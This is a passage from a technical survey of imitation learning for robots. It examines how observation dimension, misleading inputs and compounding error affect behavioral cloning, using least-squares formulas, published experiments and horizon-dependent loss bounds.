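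Rohatgi and colleagues count missing information among the causes of misspecification, and a larger network cannot supply it. In the example of the two closed drawers, the policy that opens each drawer half the time already has a class error of zero. But if the tool's hidden position counts as part of the episode, every policy that must open a drawer immediately has a total variation distance of at least 0.5 from the expert, whatever the size of its network.

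One rough test is to enlarge the network while keeping its inputs and output format fixed. If held-out log loss falls, the smaller network was too limited or harder to train. If the loss levels off well above the expert's noise, either the inputs lack information or the output format is too restrictive. The earlier comparison with a full-state policy can separate these two explanations. A lower loss may not make the policy act better, since some larger networks in the 2026 experiments covered in a later section predict the expert better without acting better.

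## Observation dimensionality: which errors rise and which do not

The dimension of an observation is the count of numbers in it, about 450,000 for the camera images in the earlier robot example and 14 for the joints. Whether imitation error rises with dimension, as is commonly claimed, depends on which error is meant, because the error floor, training error, held-out error and lost return often move in different directions. It also depends on whether the new numbers are added to the old ones or replace them, as when camera images replace a list of object positions.

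### Extra inputs and the error floor

An additional input $O'$ cannot raise the error floor, whether it is one number or a million pixels. Under log loss, this follows from $H(A \mid O, O') \leq H(A \mid O)$, and the same holds for squared error. Increasing the camera resolution cannot raise the floor either, because the coarse image can be computed from the fine one.

If the policy class can ignore the new input, the lowest loss in the class cannot rise either. Class error, the gap between that loss and the floor, can still rise. For example, if the new input lowers the floor but a linear policy cannot use the information, the best loss in the class stays the same and class error grows.

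If the expert acts on the state $S$ but the imitator gets an image $X$ instead, the error floor rises by $I(A; S \mid X)$, the information about the expert's action $A$ that the state provides and the image lacks. The number of pixels does not appear in this term. For example, an image may not show an object's mass, which a single extra number would supply. In TunnelVision, cloning failed even though the student's input was as large as the teacher's.

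Adding an input can raise the loss of the reward-optimal imitator. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be in either of two closed drawers, neither the operator nor the robot can see inside, and the operator always opens the left one. A robot that copies this matches every recording and finds the tool half the time. If the robot has an X-ray sensor, its best policy finds the tool every time but disagrees with the operator in half of the episodes. The 2021 paper on keyframe weighting claimed that high-dimensional observations raise this loss. They can, but here the loss rises because the sensor reveals where the tool is, and a sensor that output a single number identifying the drawer would have the same effect.

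### A linear example

With limited data, the number of inputs itself affects imitation error. Suppose the observation $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the expert's action is $a = \beta \cdot x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $v$. The imitator is a linear policy fitted by least squares to $n$ independent recordings, with $d < n - 1$.

On the $n$ recordings, the noise is a vector with $n$ entries that points in a random direction. By adjusting its $d$ coefficients, the policy can match any part of this vector that lies in a certain $d$-dimensional space. On average, that is a share $d/n$ of the squared noise, which the fit absorbs:

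$$\mathbb{E}[\text{training error}] = v\left(1 - \frac{d}{n}\right).$$

The absorbed noise ends up as error in the coefficients $\hat\beta$, which adds to the error on fresh demonstrations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out error}] = v + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\beta - \beta \rVert^2 = v\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

Breiman and Freedman studied this model in 1983 for at most as many inputs as recordings. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, extended the held-out formula to larger numbers of inputs. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $v = 1$:

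| Inputs $d$ | Training error of the fit | Training error of the expert's mean | Held-out error of the fit | Held-out error with hidden inputs of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.1 | 20.2 |

The expert's mean, $\beta \cdot x$, is the best possible prediction, and its expected training error is $v$ at every dimension. The fitted policy's expected training error is lower by $vd/n$. With 900 inputs, the fitted policy's error is a tenth of the best policy's on the training data but ten times as large on fresh data. This is the same effect as averaging $k$ similar recordings in the section on noise, except that $n/d$, the number of recordings per coefficient, replaces $k$.

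The last column covers partial observability. Suppose the expert also responds to inputs that the imitator lacks, and these are independent of the ones it has. Their contribution to the action, with variance $u$, looks like additional noise, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{held-out error}] = (v + u)\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

Dimension therefore multiplies the error from noise and missing information. With 500 inputs and $v = u = 1$, the error floor is 2 and estimation error adds 2 more, twice what it would add without the hidden inputs. If $v$ and $u$ are both zero, the fit recovers $\beta$ exactly from any $n \geq d$ recordings, so dimension adds no error.

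An extra input may still be worth having. Let $r = v + u$ be the variance that the current inputs leave unexplained. Adding $m$ inputs that together explain an amount $w$ of it lowers the expected held-out error only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{m}{n-d-1}.$$

With 1,000 recordings and 10 inputs, another input is worth adding if it explains at least 0.1% of the remaining variance. With 900 inputs, it must explain at least 1%. Going from 50 inputs to 500 is worthwhile only if the new inputs together explain at least 47%. Expected training error can't guide this choice because it falls even if the new inputs are pure noise.

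Robot recordings usually contain less information than the same number of independent samples, because successive frames are much alike. Foster and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, longer demonstrations do not reduce the wrong-action rate, even if the learner is choosing between only two policies. For 100 demonstrations of 2,800 steps each, the effective $n$ lies between 100 and 280,000.

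### More inputs than recordings

Once $d$ reaches $n$, the policy can fit every recording exactly, and training error is zero. Many policies now do so, and the usual convention picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Belkin and colleagues prove that its expected held-out error is infinite for $d$ between $n-1$ and $n+1$, and after that equals

$$\lVert \beta \rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) + (v+u)\left(1 + \frac{n}{d-n-1}\right),$$

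where $\beta$ covers only the observed inputs. The second term shrinks as $d$ grows, because the fit spreads the noise over many small coefficients. The first grows, because $n$ recordings reveal only $n$ of the $d$ directions in which $\beta$ could point.

Whether more inputs help in this regime depends on what they contain. In one of the paper's examples, 100 inputs influence the outcome, with a combined variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and there are 40 recordings. If the learner adds inputs in random order, the formulas give an expected error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so using all of them beats any random selection. If the influence of the inputs (the squared coefficient) instead falls off as $1/j^2$ and the learner knows the order, the best 14 inputs give an error of about 0.12. Adding 900 inputs that have no influence to the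 original 100 raises the error from 0.67 to 1.00, nearly that of a policy that ignores its inputs.

The spike near $d = n$ is partly an artifact of plain least squares. Belkin and colleagues cite work by Hastie and others in which a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients removes it. Neural network training has such penalties, some implicit, so having as many inputs as recordings is not enough reason to expect a robot policy to fail.

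### How many demonstrations different policies need

General guarantees depend on the observation's dimension only through the policy class. For a finite class, the bound from Foster and colleagues is proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$. With two candidate policies, the bound is the same for 10 inputs as for 450,000. Linear policies with $d$ coefficients, each stored in 16 bits, form a class with $\log|\Pi| \approx 11d$, so the bound grows in proportion to $d$.

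Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove a similar result for return in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*. They assume the expert scores each action by a weighted sum of $d$ known features and picks the action with the highest score. For a fixed horizon, cloning from $N$ demonstrations then loses return of order at most $d/N$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that treats every state separately loses an amount proportional to the number of states, and $d$ binary inputs can produce $2^d$ states, which is about a million for $d = 20$.

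The same paper considers a learner that must also identify the inputs on which its answer is certain to be correct. For two actions and evenly spread features, the share of inputs it cannot certify is at least of order $d^{3/2}/N$, again up to logarithmic factors. Learning where a policy is reliable therefore takes more data than learning a policy that is usually correct.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the KL divergence between the expert's episodes and those of a clone trained with log loss. With a fixed horizon and set of actions, the bound grows as $d_{\mathcal{F}}/N$ up to logarithms, where $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is roughly the number of free parameters in the policy for one step. If a fixed encoder turns each image into 256 numbers and training adjusts only a linear layer on top, $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ depends on the size of that encoding, not on the number of pixels.

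If all we know is that the expert's policy is smooth, the guarantees get much worse. For a policy with $b$ bounded derivatives, a standard result in statistics gives the best worst-case rate for the squared estimation error as

$$n^{-2b/(2b+d)}.$$

With $b = 2$, halving this error takes 2.8 times as many recordings if $d = 2$, 11 times as many if $d = 10$, and 67 million times as many if $d = 100$. If the expert is noiseless, the rate improves to $n^{-2b/d}$, but it still worsens quickly as $d$ grows. High dimension did less harm in the linear example because a linear policy's values at a few points determine it everywhere.

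Learning from images is possible despite this rate partly because images of a real scene are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. If the lighting and background are fixed, 14 joint positions and three numbers for a cup's position and angle determine the whole image. The images then have an intrinsic dimension of 17, and suitable methods achieve the rate with 17 in place of $d$. Halving the error still takes 38 times as much data, so real policies must also benefit from structure beyond smoothness. Moving shadows and changing backgrounds raise the intrinsic dimension, but higher resolution mostly does not.

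The same effect is simpler to see in linear policies. If all $d$ inputs are linear combinations of $k$ underlying numbers, both least-squares formulas hold with $k$ in place of $d$, so a thousand copies of one input produce no more error than a single copy.

### Cloning from states and from images

Most experiments report success rates rather than imitation loss, so they are better evidence about return than about held-out error. Cloned policies usually do better with a short list of positions than with images. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) reports this for three simulated manipulation tasks and attributes it to the simpler input. But replacing images with positions changes two things at once, because it shortens the input and also gives the policy the quantities it needs.

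An experiment in *Estimate, Don't Imitate* helps to separate these. Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) trained an expert for each of five simulated tasks and recorded 10,000 episodes per task. The tasks include pushing a cube across a table (PandaCube), steering two balls on a tilting tray (TraySpiral and TrayPlate), and turning a cube within a robot hand (AllegroCube). One set of clones received four frames of camera images and joint readings, and another received the full state. A third system learned to estimate the state from images and passed its estimate to the original expert, which chose the action. The table gives success rates in percent. The expert succeeds in 83% to 99% of episodes, depending on the task.

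| Task | Numbers in the state | Clone, images | Clone, state | Clone, state, three times the training | State estimated from images, then the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaSphere | 42 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| PandaCube | 66 | 5.4 | 45.7 | 86.8 | 99.2 |
| TraySpiral | 57 | 36.4 | 23.6 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| TrayPlate | 57 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 36.5 | 64.1 |
| AllegroCube | 96 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |

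The state clones clearly outperform the image clones on the first two tasks. But on PandaCube, at least, the images contained nearly all the information the expert needed, because a system that sees only images and joint readings succeeds 99.2% of the time (last column). The image clone's 5.4% must therefore be due mostly to fitting error and distribution shift. The system in the last column did have advantages, since its estimator was trained on true states and it kept the expert's own policy.

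AllegroCube separates the causes even better, and it shows that a precise control policy can be hard to clone from any input. The expert is deterministic and acts on the state alone, so the state clone faces no noise or missing information, and its error floor is zero. It has 96 input numbers instead of many thousands, yet it fails almost completely. Shcherba and colleagues also tried simpler networks up to about four times the expert's size, with three times the training, and none got above 7.0%.

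On the tray tasks, image clones beat state clones when both had the same training budget. Shcherba and colleagues suggest that images show the shape of the tray, which the state vector omits. But the expert chose its actions from that same state vector, so images cannot have lowered the error floor. At most, they made the expert's policy easier to learn. Only the state clones were also trained for longer, and those runs suggest that much of the gap arose because state clones learned more slowly.

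The choice of image encoder also affected the success rate when the pixels stayed the same. On PandaSphere, the same kind of clone succeeded 51.1% of the time with a small network trained from scratch, but only 20.7% and 38.1% of the time with two larger pretrained networks.

Errors in the estimated state matter only in directions to which the expert responds. An error $e$ changes the expert's action by approximately $Je$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the action with respect to the expert's inputs. On TrayPlate, training the estimator with equal weight on errors in all coordinates led to 28.9% success. Gradually shifting the training toward reducing errors that change the action raised this to 64.1%.

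Older results with human demonstrators are similarly mixed. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave clones either the true object positions or camera images, along with the same readings from the robot's gripper. With 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, the success rates of clones with memory differed by at most 2 percentage points between the two inputs on four simulated tasks. On the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, they succeeded 67.3% of the time with images and 19.3% with positions. With demonstrations from six operators of varying skill, they succeeded on a two-armed transport task 42.0% of the time with images and 65.3% with positions. The image policies used larger memory networks and 300,000 training steps instead of 200,000, so input size was not the only difference.

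Removing inputs could also lower success. Without the wrist camera, the success rate fell by a relative 9% on one task and 43% on another, and from 73.3% to 43.3% on a real robot placing a can in a bin. The wrist camera adds tens of thousands of values or more to each observation, but it shows the gripper close up.

### Irrelevant inputs

The cleanest way to test how observation dimension affects imitation error is to add inputs that carry no information about the task. Fewer experiments do this, and some of them also change something other than the dimension.

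In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) appended 8 or 16 random binary numbers to the state in simulated movement tasks, keeping them constant within each episode. The 1,000 demonstrations contained a limited set of patterns, sometimes only one, but the imitator could later encounter any pattern. Behavioral cloning generally did worse than the paper's own method, which learns a reward from observations, but still performed well at making a humanoid stand.

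The linear formulas assume that the extra inputs have the same distribution in training and use, but in this test the distribution changes. If a distractor always has the same value in the demonstrations, they don't show what the policy should do when that value changes. Any harm could then come from unfamiliar input values rather than from the number of inputs.

The same paper reports cloning results without distractors for bodies whose states have 6 to 78 dimensions. The clone got nearly the expert's full return on the easier task with the 6-dimensional arm. It got about 75% on running with the 78-dimensional quadruped, but only 24% with the simulated cheetah, whose state has fewer dimensions. With the humanoid, whose state has 67 dimensions in both tasks, it got 86% of the expert's return at standing and 7% at running. These tasks differ in many ways, so dimension may still have an effect,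 but it is clearly a poor predictor of difficulty.

Mandlekar and colleagues found that adding gripper velocities, or joint positions and velocities, cut the success rate of clones trained on object positions by 49% to 88% in relative terms. The same additions cut the success rate of clones trained on images by only 2% to 29%. The number of inputs alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because only a few were added. The researchers suspect overfitting to information that the tasks do not require. Velocities also reveal the previous action, so the copying described in the section on histories is another possible explanation.

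### Inputs that mislead

An input can be worse than irrelevant if it predicts the expert's action only while the expert is in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings well, but it can't make the clone start braking, because the light comes on only after the clone has braked. If the dashboard is hidden, the clone has to look for pedestrians to predict when the expert brakes.

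De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the observation in five simulated tasks. In the two tasks with short state vectors, the comparison policy got random noise in place of the previous action, so both policies had the same number of inputs. In the three Atari games, they drew a symbol for the previous action onto the image without changing the number of pixels. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the added symbol lowered both the held-out loss and the reward.

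The paper also cites results from a driving simulator, where one policy saw the car's past path and another did not. The policy that saw the past path had lower perplexity on held-out data (0.834 against 0.989; lower is better), but it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

Selecting inputs by held-out loss would keep the harmful one, so de Haan and colleagues select them by how well the policy performs when it is run. They first train a single network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out and an extra input marking which ones are missing, which in effect gives one policy for every subset. They then run the network with different subsets, fit a simple model of how each input affects the return, and keep the inputs that help. On the two tasks with short state vectors, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes.

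For images, the method first needs to compress each image into a short code whose numbers represent separate features, because single pixels don't correspond to causes. With codes of 30 to 50 numbers, it performed as well in two of the three games as a policy trained without the symbol. Asking the expert for labels, instead of measuring return, did not work in the games.

Misleading inputs need not involve past actions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the hand should go to the cup's position $c$, and the bowl's position $g$, measured from its usual place beside the cup, equals $c$ in every demonstration. The policy

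$$\pi(c, g) = w c + (1 - w) g$$

fits perfectly for any $w$. Least squares with the smallest coefficients picks $w = 1/2$. If someone later moves the bowl by 10 cm, the hand misses the cup by 5 cm. Held-out demonstrations do not reveal the problem, because the bowl stands next to the cup in those as well. More recordings of the same kind do not help either, but a few with the bowl elsewhere would.

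Current systems still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that are misled by background objects, tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint, or respond little to changes in the written instruction. One explanation it cites for the weak response to instructions is that the many visual inputs outweigh the few words, which would be a genuine effect of dimension. According to the paper, each known case has needed its own remedy, except that querying the expert during the robot's own attempts works more generally but is expensive. Park and Levine also include strong dependence on input features among the puzzles that more data does not reliably solve, and a later section covers their experiment.

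A larger observation has more inputs that could be misleading, so the risk of error may well grow with dimension, though a single misleading number can be enough to cause it.

### Compressing what the network keeps

If irrelevant detail causes estimation error, a network that discards it should do better with the same inputs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, tested this with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much the network's internal summary $Z$ retains of its input features $X$:

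$$\text{loss} = \lVert \pi(x) - a \rVert^2 + \beta\, I(X; Z).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second small network estimates the mutual information during training. The argument for the penalty rests on a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{held-out error} - \text{training error} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2 I(X;Z) + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound depends on $I(X;Z)$, the information the network's representation keeps about its inputs, and not on the number of inputs. A network with a million inputs that keeps little information about them has a better guarantee than one with a hundred inputs that keeps everything. However, $I(X;Z)$ is typically infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, which weakens the theory. Estimates of it are finite, but they don't measure the quantity in the bound.

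In simulation, the penalty raised average success for every architecture tested. With a standard image network, the average over 14 tasks rose from 73.4% to 78.1%. On 40 tasks with language instructions, the best architecture with the penalty reached 53.8%, and the best without it reached 48.4%. On one group of ten tasks, the estimated information fell to a quarter of its original value while success rose by 7.7 percentage points. The penalty also helped when there were only 10 demonstrations.

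Gains were small in a benchmark where the images show little besides the robot and one object, as expected if the penalty works by removing irrelevant detail. Many individual gains are smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The researchers also chose $\beta$ separately for each experiment, and on the first benchmark they reported the checkpoint with the highest success. The consistency of the gains across architectures is better evidence for the penalty than any single gain.

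These experiments didn't vary the number of inputs, so they don't show that large observations cause errors. They suggest that the amount of detail a network retains predicts errors better than the size of its observation does.

### Which readings of the claim hold

The following table is derived from the split of the imitation loss and the least-squares formulas, and is not a published theorem. The column on added inputs assumes that the policy class can ignore those inputs.

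| Quantity | Inputs added to the observation | Images in place of a state that contains all the expert acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Error floor | falls or stays the same | rises if the images hide something that affects the expert's action |
| Lowest loss in the policy class | falls or stays the same | can rise or fall |
| Training error of the best fit | falls or stays the same | can rise or fall |
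| Held-out error with limited data | rises if the inputs explain too little | often rises, but can fall |
| Best return available to the class | rises or stays the same | can rise or fall |
| Return of the clone | can rise or fall | can rise or fall |

Adding observation dimensions raises held-out error when demonstrations are limited, the new inputs are mostly irrelevant, and the expert's actions contain noise or depend on something hidden. With flexible policies, held-out error can rise even without noise. The error floor does not rise, and training error usually falls.

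One can test whether dimensionality is the problem for a particular robot by appending random numbers to its observations, drawn afresh from the same distribution in training and deployment, and retraining the policy. Since these numbers leave the error floor unchanged, any consistent rise in held-out error comes from fitting the policy. If adding 100 such inputs makes no difference, the number of inputs is probably not what limits the policy, and the remaining candidates are information missing from the observations and misleading inputs.

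## How imitation error turns into lost reward

Imitation loss measures mistakes in the situations the expert reaches, but return depends on the situations the imitator reaches, which its own mistakes help determine. For example, a driver who stays in the middle of the lane records no frames from the shoulder. An imitator that drifts there has to act on images unlike any in its training data, so it will probably make more mistakes and drift further. Researchers call the change in situations distribution shift and the resulting growth in mistakes compounding error.

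### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic, each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks the wrong action in a share $\varepsilon$ of steps when the expert is in control. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's loss in return can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is short:

1. Let the expert and the imitator start in the same state and face the same random events. Until they first disagree, they have taken the same actions, so they are in the same state.
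2. If they first disagree at step $t$, it is in a state that the expert reaches at step $t$. The probability of this is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the imitator's error rate at that step of the demonstrations.
3. Assume the worst about what follows: the imitator earns nothing in the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, and the expert would have earned 1 in each.

Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \leq H \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t = \varepsilon H^2.$$

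One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

The table shows the expected loss if the imitator errs with probability 0.001 at each step. In the middle column, the first mistake eliminates all later reward. In the last column, each mistake loses one step's reward, and the imitator then continues as before. The longest horizon is roughly the length of an average recording from the two-armed robot in the first section.

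| Horizon $H$ | Loss if the first mistake is final | Loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 2,800 | 1,862 | 2.8 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the condition for linear growth. Let $Q^E_t(s,a)$ be the return from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then takes over. Replacing the expert with the imitator one step at a time gives

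$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\big[Q^E_t(s_t, \pi_E(s_t)) - Q^E_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big] \leq u H \varepsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the rate of wrong actions in the states that the imitator itself reaches. If the expert can steer a drifting car back within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows linearly with $H$. If a mistake knocks the cup off the table, $u$ can be close to $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

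A small $u$ means only that the *expert* could recover, which is not enough for cloning to work. A clone trained on demonstrations that contain no recoveries may have a low error on those demonstrations and a high $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$.

### Good experts are easier to copy

Also in 2010, Syed and Schapire allowed the expert's policy to be stochastic in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. They prove that a deterministic clone loses at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$ in reward if its wrong-action rate is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. The square root comes from sorting states by how often the expert takes the clone's action. The expert takes it with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in all but a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of states. Those exceptional states and the disagreements in the other states can each reduce the reward by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$.

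If the expert's return is within $\Delta$ of the best possible, the loss is at most $4\varepsilon H^3 + \Delta$. Halving the error rate halves the first term but lowers the general bound by only 29%. This is because a good expert randomizes mostly between actions of similar value. In the extreme case, an optimal expert picks one of two actions at random in every state. A deterministic clone then disagrees with the expert at least half the time but loses no return.

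These guarantees are useful only when the error rate is very low. Even with $\Delta = 0$, both are below the trivial limit of $H$ only if $\varepsilon < 1/(4H^2)$, which for $H = 100$ means fewer than one wrong action in 40,000. Almost any error floor is higher than that, in which case neither bound rules out losing all the reward. The true loss can still be small. In the example with two equally good actions, it is zero even though the error floor is 50%.

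### Limits for a table of states

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, study a learner that sees the full state and can store a separate action for each of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states at each step. Such a learner can represent any expert, so it has no class error and no missing information. From $N$ demonstrations of a deterministic expert, cloning loses return of order at most

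$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}.$$

No method has a better worst case than behavioral cloning, even one that queries the expert while acting, because the learner has no information about states it has not yet reached. A stochastic expert adds at most a factor of $\log N$. In this setting, expert noise therefore causes no lasting loss of reward relative to the expert, although it keeps the imitation loss above zero however much data there is.

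Knowing how actions change the state lets Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss for a deterministic expert to order $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$. For $H = 100$, this cuts the number of demonstrations needed by about a factor of ten. Their method copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, it chooses actions to match how often the expert visits each state.

They also point out a gap in the original argument for quadratic growth. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose reward on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, but cloning would not produce such a policy. After a single demonstration, cloning loses no reward in that example.

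### Log loss and whole episodes

Foster and colleagues remove the explicit dependence on the horizon by comparing whole episodes instead of single steps. Let $P^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability of episode $\tau$ under policy $\pi$, and let the total reward lie between 0 and $R$. For a deterministic expert and any imitator $\hat\pi$, they prove

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 4R \cdot D^2_{\mathrm{H}}\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi_E}\big), \qquad D^2_{\mathrm{H}}(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2.$$

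This is the squared Hellinger distance from the section on noise, but on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Cloning with log loss picks the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely. If the class contains the expert, the distance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof counts the episodes that contain any disagreement. The two policies are in the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of such an episode is the same whichever policy is in control. Distribution shift therefore adds nothing to the bound when whole episodes are counted, and an episode can lose at most $R$ however many mistakes it contains. Suppose a clone gets all 100 steps wrong in one episode out of 1,000 and is otherwise perfect. Its wrong-action rate is 0.001, so the step-by-step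 argument bounds its loss at $0.1R$. But it disagrees with the expert in only 0.1% of episodes, so it loses at most $0.001R$.

The horizon can still affect the loss through the other terms. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, instead of a single network used at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $H$, which brings back the quadratic growth found by Rajaraman and colleagues.

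The rate of $1/n$ depends on the expert being deterministic. One contradicting action is then enough to exclude a deterministic candidate, so a candidate that departs from the expert in a share $p$ of episodes survives $n$ demonstrations with probability only $(1-p)^n$. If the expert mixes two actions, the learner has to estimate frequencies, and telling a 50/50 mix from a 51/49 mix takes on the order of 10,000 observations. The bound becomes, up to constants,

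$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + R \log n \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected return. For an optimal expert, $\sigma^2$ is zero, because every action it takes is equally good. This recovers the advantage that Syed and Schapire found. For other random experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general. (Here the target is the expert's own return. Matching the clean version of a noisy expert can take exponentially many demonstrations, as Sriraman and colleagues showed.)

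In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues gave the clone the same network architecture as the expert and scaled rewards to a fixed range. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the reward the clone lost. The loss did rise with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy.

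### What an error floor does to these guarantees

The bound in terms of distance holds for any imitator, but the distance goes to zero only if the class contains the expert. Suppose that no policy in the class has a wrong-action rate below $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$. Cloning by wrong-action rate then has a bound of order

$$RH\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right),$$

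and Foster and colleagues note that this is tight in general. More data removes only the first term.

They also give a version without $H$, but it measures the remaining mismatch between whole episodes, which usually grows with the horizon. If an imitator can never give the expert's action a probability above 0.999, its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at least 0.098 over 100 steps and 0.79 over 1,000.

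Song and colleagues looked for this effect in students that imitate a privileged expert from images. They divided the lost reward by the horizon and by the error in predicting actions, so any remaining growth with the horizon would indicate compounding. This ratio grew strongly for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks with a realizable expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data.

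When the expert can't be matched, distance from the expert may rank policies in the wrong order. In the example of the two closed drawers, a robot that guesses acts differently from the operator in half of all episodes and loses 0.5 in reward. A robot that looks first acts differently in every episode, which is the maximum distance, but loses only 0.1. An upper bound on loss based on distance therefore can't show that looking first is better than guessing.

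Matching the expert is sometimes the wrong goal. A perfect copy of the expert who reaches for the wrong side 10% of the time has a distance of zero, but it repeats the expert's mistakes even if the imitator sees enough to succeed every time. The guarantees so far all limit $J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)$, but not $J(\pi_{\text{reward}}) - J(\hat\pi)$, the shortfall from the best policy available to the imitator.

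### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements is not a useful measure of error when actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. A deterministic clone that is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step never takes exactly the expert's action, so its Hellinger distance from the expert is as large as possible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner approximates a function from $n$ exact samples. Its typical error falls to about $1/n$, but it still takes the wrong action 100% of the time.

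The effect of imitation errors depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If the clone and its environment together multiply a deviation by 0.95 at each step, new errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 20 mm. If they multiply it by 1.05, a single error of 1 mm grows to about 130 mm in 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can produce errors that grow over time even if deviations die out both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it. They construct two possible environments, each with its own expert, whose policy stabilizes that environment and destabilizes the other. The demonstrations vary only in directions where the two environments look identical, so the learner can't tell which corrections to make in the direction the demonstrations never show. Any simple policy that imitates the demonstrated actions well makes errors grow in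 at least one of the environments. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would imitate the experts poorly.

Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the action error that a good learner achieves on the expert's states after $n$ demonstrations. A method that returns a simple policy then has a worst-case loss of at least

$$C \min\left\{1.05^H\, \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}.$$

A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that is the same in every state. The constants $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the function can change and bend. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Recording rewards would not help, because both environments have the same reward function.

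Without an error floor, more demonstrations reduce $\varepsilon_n$, but the number needed to offset the factor $1.05^H$ grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. With a floor of only 0.001, the product $1.05^H\varepsilon_n$ reaches 1 by about 140 steps, however many demonstrations are used.

The result concerns a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways out:

- The demonstrations can be spread out enough to show how the expert corrects deviations in every direction. The loss then grows only linearly with $H$.
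- The learner can know the dynamics and consider only policies that keep the robot stable.
- The policy can be less simple, for example by making its randomness depend on the state or by committing to several actions at a time.

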